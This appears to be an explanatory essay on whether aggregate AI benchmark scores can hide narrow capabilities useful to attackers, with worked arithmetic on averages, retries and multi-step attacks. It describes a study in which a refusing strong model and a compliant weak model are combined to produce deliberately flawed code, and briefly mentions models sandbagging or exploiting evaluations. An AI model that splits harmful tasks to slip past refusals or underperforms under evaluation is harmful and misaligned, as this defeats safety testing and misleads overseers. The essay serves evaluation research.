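# Do aggregate benchmark scores miss narrow AI abilities that attackers could use?

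## What does an aggregate benchmark score report?

Developers and outside testers measure AI models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, with a rule for marking the answers. The model's score is the share of answers it gets right. An aggregate score is a single number that averages a model's results over many items or several benchmarks. Leaderboards rank models by these scores, and researchers use the scores to track progress over the years.

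Someone who wants to break into a company's network may need a model to do only one thing well, on one kind of software, regardless of how it scores in chemistry or law. A model could have a low average score and still be good at that one thing. Whether this happens often enough to matter for security is an empirical question, but averaging limits how much anyone can learn from a single score.

What a model can do (its capabilities) also differs from what it tends to do (its propensities), a distinction that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. A model that could write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but refuses nearly every request for one has the capability but a low propensity. The subject here is capability, partly because users can still sometimes get harmful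 outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, as Bengio and colleagues note. Test scores can mix the two, because testers often mark a refusal as a wrong answer. A low score may then reflect refusals as much as inability.

### Items, averages and error margins

The simplest aggregate score is mean accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen stock of similar questions. On that assumption every score has a standard error, which measures how far the score would typically wander if the tester drew a fresh set of items. For items that are simply right or wrong, with accuracy p and n items,

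standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score give the usual 95% confidence interval. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 items right has an accuracy of 40%, a standard error of 1.55 percentage points and a margin of about ±3 points. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

That formula assumes that items are independent, which is not true of many tests. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of them. When Miller allowed for this grouping in one set of real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

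A benchmark percentage can also be read as a measure of two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the choice of test questions adds random variation. One model can therefore score clearly higher than another on the benchmark while the data leave it unclear which is better at that kind of question. Security decisions depend almost entirely on generalized accuracy, since attackers won't be asking the benchmark's own questions.

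NIST's *New Report*, the summary that accompanied the publication, gives a small example of what an average leaves out. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is valid. The models' results on any given question were more consistent for the penguin problems than for Formal Fallacies, but they varied more from one question to the next. An average of 83% could describe either models that consistently answer most questions correctly and consistently fail a few, or models that are slightly unreliable on every question.

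### Averaging over categories, and composite indices

A tester can average scores on a benchmark with several subjects over items or over subjects. Averaging over items gives the most weight to the subject with the most items. To average over subjects, the tester takes the mean score within each subject and then the mean of those means, so a subject with 50 items counts as much as one with 900.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index draws on nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up 25% of the total. These weights are a judgement, and the firm has changed them. Version 4.3, from September 2026, used somewhat different categories, with weights of 30, 20, 30 and 20%. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning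 researcher who republishes the firm's figures, gives the example of the model Mistral Large 4. Its total of 26.0 combines 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. If knowledge work had a weight of 40% and the other categories 20% each, the total would be 29.0.

A weighted average still needs every model to have taken every test. A composite index, as the term is used here, is an aggregate score that uses a statistical model to combine many benchmarks, even when some models lack results on some of them. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI. Its method is related to item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on a common scale. Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* describes a computer-based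 test that fifty or more people take at the same time, each with a different random set of items. Item response theory makes it possible to score all of them despite these differences.

AI models are in much the same position as those candidates, since few of them have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that sets out the method behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what a complete table would hold. They assume that

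predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. If the slope is 2 and capability exceeds difficulty by one unit, it predicts 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α, across all models and benchmarks at once, that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model earns a high C by doing well on benchmarks that other capable models found hard. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI has set the scale of the published index so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

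An aggregate score is useful because it draws on far more data than any one test and still separates models after individual benchmarks have saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. It also predicts a separate measure, the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data to compare.

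The same paper acknowledges that no single number can fully describe what a model can do, and that it uses one for simplicity. A less obvious limitation is that its method uses benchmark averages, whereas classical item response theory uses the result on each item. MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 questions across many subjects, enters the calculation as one percentage. The paper uses averages because item-level results are not public for many benchmarks. As a side effect, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even if every model's answers stayed the same. More importantly for this question, averaging removes any unevenness in a model's results within a benchmark before the index is computed.

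### How a total can hide a strength

Take any subset of a test's items that share a feature, such as a topic, a skill or a setting, and call it a slice. If the slice makes up a share w of the items, then

overall score = w × (score on the slice) + (1 − w) × (score on the rest).

This holds for every test because it follows from the definition of an average. A local capability is an ability in a small set of tasks or contexts that is well above what one would expect from the model's aggregate score. In the identity, the score on the slice is far above the overall score, and w is small.

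Suppose that a test has 1,000 items and that 20 of them concern one kind of task, say finding a particular type of flaw in network software. Here w is 0.02. A model scores 40% overall and gets none of the 20 right, so it must have solved 400 of the other 980, or 40.8%. Its successor gets 18 of the 20 right, which is 90%, and performs exactly as before on everything else. The total goes from 400 to 418. A model that was useless at this task has become very good at it, and its overall score has gone up by 1.8 points, from 40% to 41.8%, well inside the margin of ±3 points around either total. (The margin on the difference between two totals is wider still, about ±4.3 points, if the tester compares them as though they came from separate tests.)

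By the same identity, an overall score of 40% is compatible with any score on the slice from 0 to 100%. Across that range, the score on the rest of the benchmark would change only from 40.8% to 38.8%, and neither figure would be surprising.

Miller recommends comparing two models item by item when both have taken the same test, because much of the noise then cancels. If the 18 newly solved items are the only ones that changed, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.4 points, and a rise of 1.8 points is clearly detectable. But two versions of a real model usually differ on other items too. If another 100 items change, 50 in each direction, the margin of error on the difference goes back up to about ±2.1 points, and the rise is again too small to detect. Even when the comparison does detect the rise, it doesn't show where on the test it came from, since 18 new successes scattered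 over the whole test would produce the same 1.8 points.

Scoring the 20 items separately settles the matter. With 18 successes out of 20, a standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%; with none out of 20, it runs from 0% to about 16%. Wide intervals are a real drawback of small slices, but these two are far from overlapping. The evidence for the new ability was strong, but averaging it with 980 unrelated results made it look weak.

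The tester partly determines w. If the same 20 items formed one of ten equally weighted categories, w would be 10% and the total would rise by 9 points. A composite index usually makes the effect smaller instead. Suppose the 1,000-item test is one of ten benchmarks the model has taken, all with a slope of 1, and the model scores about 40% on each. A rise of 1.8 points on that test then lifts the estimated capability C by roughly 0.0075 units. Ho and colleagues found the leading models improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the jump from 0% to 90% on the 20 items would look like five days of ordinary progress. That is roughly 0.2 points on the published index, where Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.7 with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

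This arithmetic doesn't establish that real models have such abilities. The example assumes that one skill improves sharply while all the others stay the same, and skills may not behave like that. A model that learns to find one type of flaw will probably have become better at reading code in general, which would raise its scores on many other items and move the total by much more than 1.8 points. The more closely abilities rise and fall together, the less an average can hide, and how closely they do so has to be measured.

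### Three ways to miss an ability

An ability that disappears in an average is the easiest kind of missed ability to find, because the model has already answered the relevant test items. The tester only needs to break the results down by subset of items, provided someone kept the item-level results and the tester has some idea which subset to look at.

An ability can also be missing from the test altogether. Then w is zero, and the score on the slice drops out of the identity. This was nearly the case for cybersecurity in the best-known composite index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the documentation for versions of the index that cover a single field, states that the general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks". To produce a Cyber ECI, Epoch AI had to add 34 and refit the statistical model. The versions for mathematics and software engineering needed no new tests, because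 the general index already had benchmarks in both fields. Comparing these versions with the general index shows some of a model's unevenness. For example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a model at 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. A Cyber ECI only partly solves this problem, because it also averages over many kinds of security task.

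Finally, a test may include the right items, but the model may fail them because of weak elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training. If a tester asks once, with a plain prompt and no tools, and records a zero, that zero counts in the slice as well as the total, so breaking the data down differently won't reveal the ability. Bengio and colleagues observe that results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. They also describe experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, which researchers call sandbagging.

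### Reporting results by subgroup

Machine learning researchers began breaking totals down because totals had hidden weaknesses. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy was between about 88% and 94%. No system's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the worst system was wrong 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had to assemble their own photographs because the existing face datasets consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people. In the terms used above, w for darker-skinned women had been very small, so a system could do badly on them and barely lower its total.

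An aggregate score can also hide poor performance on subgroups that are harder to think of checking than skin type or gender. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging, where a dataset can contain clinically important subgroups that nobody has labelled. They called it hidden stratification. In one of their examples, a model detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for the condition. The model did much better on those patients than on the ones without a drain, for whom a diagnosis would still have been useful.

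In a 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued that aggregate metrics, together with a lack of access to the underlying results, prevented other researchers from working out where a system succeeds and where it fails. They asked for results to be broken down by features of the test items and published item by item.

The identity applies equally to strengths and weaknesses, so the same remedy works for both. But people probably discover the two in different ways. Those who use a system every day run into its failures and complain, while a strength nobody has looked for can go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

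The uneven capabilities of AI models were a standard finding by 2026. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, call capabilities "jagged", meaning that models do well on some difficult tasks but fail at others that look simpler. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. They conclude that this variability makes it hard to assess capabilities "with a single metric".

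They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world. Most of their evidence for the gap concerns scores that are too flattering, not scores that miss dangerous strengths. For example, an agent may write code that works but needs a good deal of further effort from people before they can use it. They do warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, but they attribute this to models increasingly telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, rather than to averaging.

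## Why might an attacker care more about a model's best tasks than its average?

An average describes a model well for someone who will use it on much the same mix of tasks as the test, as a firm that buys one assistant for all its staff roughly does. For someone who needs help with a single kind of task, the share w is effectively 100%, whatever it was in the benchmark. Attackers may care more about a model's best tasks because they can choose the task, choose the model, and often try again after a failure.

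### Choosing the task and the model

A defender has to protect every part of a system because an intruder needs only one way in. If a model can find only one type of software flaw, an attacker can look for companies whose software is likely to have it. This helps a criminal who will take money from anyone more than a spy who wants the files of one particular ministry, because the spy mostly can't choose a target to suit the model.

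Success rates can differ a lot even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the AI agents used by the company's researchers, meaning models that work through a task with tools and little supervision, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Differences in length and difficulty may explain some of the spread. Still, anyone free to choose just one of these jobs can pick the one with the highest success rate, an option that a manager who needs all three done doesn't have.

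In *On Jaggedness*, a short essay mostly about economic output, Coey (2026) writes that a model's best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as in searching for a proof that is easy to check, while worst-case performance matters more when one failure can be catastrophic. An attack can involve both situations, because an intruder may need to find only one flaw to exploit but may be detected after a single mistake inside the victim's network.

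An attacker can also pick whichever available model is best at the task, so restricting one model may not remove the ability. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. But some observers, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Attackers may also have options well below the leading models. The security company AISLE has tested small, cheap models to see whether they could find serious flaws.

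### Trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give an attacker about an 87% chance of at least one success. Thirty-five attempts give slightly better than even odds. A tester who gave the model one attempt at each of many such tasks would record a score of about 2%, which looks like near-total inability.

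The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but this is often false. A model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. Suppose the 2% is an average over many targets, and the model succeeds 20% of the time on one target in ten and never on the others. A hundred attempts at a target picked at random then have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, not 87%. If the model always succeeds on 2% of targets and never on the rest, repetition adds nothing. For a given average success rate, the chance of at least one success is highest when every target is equally hard, because extra attempts are mostly wasted on targets where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

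Real results show a good deal of this correlation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts would have produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks, but the actual proportion was about two-thirds.

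However, a model that fails every run of a task may still be able to do it. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model with a 2% chance of success would fail all six runs 89% of the time. An attacker willing to try a few hundred times might have succeeded at some of the tasks that the model failed in every run. An attacker can also vary the attempts by changing the instructions, the tools or the target.

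An attacker can easily retry when they see at once whether an attempt worked and lose almost nothing if it fails. Someone searching for flaws in a program, for example, can often run a copy on their own computer. A false lead then uses up some computing time, and the program's owner never learns of it.

Each attempt in a laboratory may use up materials that are hard to replace and take weeks to produce a result. An attacker with enough material for only five attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all. An attempt may also give no clear result to check, so a novice who gets a hundred confident answers from a model may be unable to tell the good advice from the bad.

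On a live system, defenders may notice a failure. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of success and a separate probability d of alerting the defenders, which ends the attack. Even an attacker with unlimited patience then succeeds with probability

p / (p + d).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection, an attacker who keeps retrying has about a 29% chance of succeeding before being caught. Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, so it can limit the value of retries even if the model stays the same.

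### How reliable does the model have to be?

METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. These lengths are the expert's times, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

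An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours or more, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Secondary accounts of the 80% horizon differ. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours. With either figure, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the feasible task four or five times shorter. If the curve kept the same shape, requiring 95% success would shorten it to between 30 and 50 minutes. That is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

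Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliable performance. He is right about an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it, but 50% is more than enough for an attacker who can easily retry, since four independent attempts at that rate produce at least one success 94% of the time. An attacker who could accept a 10% or 2% success rate could try tasks longer than the 50% horizon, though METR's tasks are too short to show how much longer.

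The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is more certain than the hours themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would probably move both horizons by a similar factor, so their ratio would change little. However, the same ratio can reflect different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Mythos Preview's horizons, three or four hours and sixteen hours, are both above that range, so the gap between them reflects a real increase in difficulty.

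Whether these horizons carry over to an attack depends on the attack's conditions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that few of its tasks involve a limited resource and very few punish mistakes. The horizons therefore describe forgiving conditions and would probably be shorter on a live network with alert defenders. They are also much shorter for everyday work. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks inside AI companies at about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

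But an attacker who chooses the task can avoid much of that mess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's more recent results, which cover longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The article links the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check the answer. Those are also the tasks an attacker can retry most easily, so the tasks on which models improve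 fastest may overlap with those on which an attacker needs only one success.

### Dividing an attack into steps

Most serious attacks need several things to go right in a row. Coey has a simple model of such chains, which he wrote for production in general. Each of n steps has a probability of success for the human, qᴴ, and for the AI, qᴬᴵ. If it costs little to split the work, each step goes to whichever does it better, and

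chance of completing the chain = max(qᴴ₁, qᴬᴵ₁) × max(qᴴ₂, qᴬᴵ₂) × … × max(qᴴₙ, qᴬᴵₙ).

In a hypothetical five-step attack, the attacker is good at every step except the third, which they can barely do. The model is poor at every step except that one.

| Step | Human | Model | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
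| 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Whole chain | 3.3% | 0.5% | 39% |

The human and the model together are twelve times as likely to succeed as the human alone, although the model's average success rate per step is only 0.36, about half the human's 0.73. Raising the model's success rate on the other four steps from 0.3 to 0.8 would greatly increase its average but leave their joint chance of success at 39%, because the human would still do those steps. Raising the model's rate on the third step alone from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase their joint chance to 59%.

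In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. A person could work around that weakness by planning the sequence and giving the model one step at a time. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so they depend less on this help.

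By the same arithmetic, a novice with a 0.3 probability of success at each step completes the chain 0.2% of the time alone and 0.5% of the time with the model. The uplift (the increase in the chance of success from using the model) is a fraction of a percentage point, compared with 36 points for the skilled attacker. One strong ability helps most when the attacker already has nearly everything else, so an evaluator needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they already have and which steps they must complete.

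### Combining models

The model's partner in the chain can be another model instead of a person. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a set of models. At each turn the attacker picks one, sees its output and decides what to do next. The attack succeeds as soon as any output meets the attacker's goal. Testing a single model covers only the case where the attacker has one model.

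In their main experiment, they tried to produce working code with a planted security flaw, using 300 combinations of programming task and flaw. They paired three versions of Claude 3, then among the most capable models, with five weaker open models. The Claude models nearly always refused the harmful request, while the weaker models nearly always answered but often couldn't write working code. In each pair, the stronger model did the difficult but harmless part and the weaker one did the easy but harmful part.

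The largest gain came from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, which succeeded 43% of the time together and no more than about 3% alone. Other pairs gained much less. Mixtral 8x7B went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 2 13B went from 0% to 4%. Dividing the task was not enough by itself. When Jones and colleagues gave both parts to the same model, Claude 3 Opus stayed at 0% and Mistral 7B fell from 24% to 17%. The gain came from pairing models that failed for different reasons.

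The percentages are rough because GPT-4 judged whether the code worked and contained the flaw, and Claude 3 Opus had helped generate the test questions. The experiment also partly measures propensity, since Claude's zeros came from refusals. But whether a model can't do a step or won't, an attacker can get past the problem by using another model that can and will. Even accurate separate scores for the two models would not have predicted the 43%.

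### When breadth matters more

The argument largely reverses for a fully autonomous attack. Nobody takes over the difficult steps, so the model's own success probabilities multiply, and one very low probability makes the product very low. Compare the specialist in the table with a generalist that succeeds at every step with probability 0.5. Working alone, the generalist completes the chain 3.1% of the time and the specialist 0.5%, which matches the ranking by average score. With the skilled human, the specialist does better, at 39% against 33%, even though its average is lower.

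Retries can make up for a weak step, but only if the model can check each step before starting the next. If the specialist gets up to ten independent attempts at every step and can tell when it has succeeded, it completes the whole chain alone about 89% of the time. If it can check for success only at the end, ten attempts at the full chain succeed about 5% of the time. Correlation between attempts also matters, because retries don't help with a step the model cannot do.

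Some attacks are also hard to divide. Coey points out that messy jobs often bundle tasks together, so that one worker has to do several of them because too much depends on shared context. Suppose whoever does the third step must also do the fourth. The model's chance on that pair is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, still better than the human's 0.045, but the chance for the whole chain drops from 39% to 13%. If the second step belongs to the bundle too, the chance for the whole chain is 4.4%, hardly more than the human manages alone. A model's strength at one step is therefore worth much less when the attacker must also use the model for steps it does badly. Coey adds that people can reorganise work to make it easier to divide when there is enough to gain, and an attacker has the same incentive.

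Finally, the attacker has to know where the model is strong. That is hard to guess when capabilities are jagged, and One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* describes the exact abilities of AI as often a mystery. In the five-step example, an attacker who wrongly trusts the model with the first step as well cuts the joint chance from 39% to 13%. But an attacker doesn't need to know everything the model can do. People usually know which step they're stuck on, and can try several models on that step alone. If the result is easy to check, they will soon find out whether any of the models can do it. Otherwise, they may never discover a strength the model has, or may rely on one it lacks.

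## How much does overall ability tell us about ability at one task?

An overall score predicts ability at one task better when abilities are more strongly correlated across models. If the correlation were perfect, the model with the highest average would also be the best at every task, and testing for narrow strengths would be unnecessary. Real models come closer to this than their reputation for uneven abilities suggests.

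### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension along which most scores rise and fall together.

AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means both benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

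Researchers often use principal component analysis to measure how strong the general factor is. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures the most variance between models. If the first component explained 100% of the variance, one number per model would be enough to work out all of that model's scores. With twelve unrelated benchmarks and about a hundred models, it would explain around 15% by chance.

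Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which suits the purpose because one firm runs all the tests in the same way. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation. Four of the twelve imitate paid professional work, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the same firm's data on 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

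The figure for cybersecurity is even higher. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a reliability audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that one component explained 95.25% of the variance across 23 tasks. This is the result most relevant to attackers, but it comes from only ten models.

Another way to test the general factor is to use it to predict unseen scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced a set of standard benchmarks to a few dimensions and used those to predict other abilities, including how well models work as agents. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a much larger collection of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for only 23.3% of the possible combinations. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them by describing each model with two numbers. Half of the predictions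 were within 4.6 percentage points of the actual score. They then repeated the test for each of 27 models, using only data from before the model's release plus five of its own scores. The median error was 4.83 points.

Someone who knows a new model's scores on a few science, mathematics and coding tests can make a good guess at most of its other published scores.

### What one factor leaves unexplained

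A large share of variance can still leave a good deal of room for individual strengths, because spread depends on the square root of variance. If one factor explains 80% of the variance and scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, then

standard deviation of what remains = 15 × √(1 − 0.80) = 6.7 points.

General ability explains four-fifths of the variance in models' scores on one task, but accounting for it reduces the standard deviation by only a little over half. If general ability predicts a score of 40%, the actual score will usually lie between about 27% and 53%. The same calculation gives quite different remaining standard deviations across the analyses.

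| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance one factor explains | Leftover spread, if scores have a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95.25% | 3.3 points |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% | 6.8 points |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 7.5 points |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% | 10.6 points |

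The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which analyses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores with estimates from the most similar models, so the 50% is less certain than Zhu's figure. The prediction errors in Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest a figure near the middle of the table. If those errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.8.

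These figures are averages over benchmarks, and some benchmarks fit the general factor much worse than others. Epoch AI also computed the rank correlation between its overall index and each benchmark. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. If they are treated as ordinary correlations, the spread in scores that the index doesn't explain would be about 4 points for the best-fitting benchmark and 13 for the worst.

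An attacker can also pick a task that the model is unusually good at. On any one benchmark picked in advance, a model has about a 2% chance of beating its prediction by 13.4 points (two standard deviations of the leftovers). Over 20 benchmarks, if the leftovers are independent, it has a 37% chance of doing so at least once, and its largest gap above prediction will average 12.5 points.

Some of the leftover variation is measurement error. A benchmark of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points for a model that gets half of them right. Removing that error reduces the unevenness in the example from 6.7 points to 5.7. Even without this correction, a score 50 points away from the prediction on a whole benchmark would be off by more than seven standard deviations, which is practically impossible if the leftover variation follows anything like a bell curve. The general factor therefore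 makes very large hidden strengths unlikely for ordinary models on whole benchmarks.

### Old models, new models and specialists

The share of variance that one factor explains depends heavily on which models are compared. A 2019 model does worse than a 2025 model on almost everything, so almost any two tests will correlate highly across a set that includes both. Epoch AI gives this caution about its own figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5, while a reading test called Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024.

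In the 80% example, general ability accounts for a spread of 13.4 points and everything else for 6.7. If the comparison includes only recent models whose general ability has a spread of 5 points, general ability explains 36% of the variance instead of 80%, even though everything else still has a spread of 6.7 and the models are as uneven as before. Attackers normally choose among models available at the same time, so they are closer to the second situation.

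Zhu estimated that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. When he removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the main factor's share of the variance the benchmarks share fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. He stresses that the trend isn't noise, since later models really are better. The general factor is still strong after this adjustment, but weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

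Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one factor. Zhu lists earlier studies that found one factor in 591 models, three in 29 and eight in 60, and he attributes the disagreement partly to the rules for deciding when a factor is real. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes it to the tests, which may not cover a wide enough range of abilities for this kind of analysis. In Zhu's data, the usual rules supported a single factor, and the four tests of paid work did not form a separate one. But when he hid each of those four tests in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors did better than one under the statistical methods that fitted best. The gain was modest and would cut the leftover spread in the 80% example from 6.7 points to about 6.1. The single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

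How far this applies to a specialised model depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The difference matters for security because, in the contingent world, somebody with enough data and computing power could build a model that is strong at one dangerous task and mediocre at the rest. The correlations among commercial models would not help anyone foresee such a model, because the developers of commercial models try to improve everything.

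Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Models that scored high on this component were good at using computers to carry out tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not automatically made its models outstanding at mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't regard it as strong evidence.

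### Inside a benchmark

The analyses described so far all use benchmark averages, so they can't show whether a model is excellent at one type of software flaw and useless at all the others. Zhu explicitly leaves individual questions out of his study. The 18 correct answers out of 20 in the earlier example would not be visible in any of these analyses.

Item response theory can look inside a benchmark because it uses the answer to each question. Its multidimensional form gives each model several abilities instead of one. With two of them,

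chance of a correct answer = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, d is its difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Researchers don't have to tell the method which questions belong together. It estimates all these quantities from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

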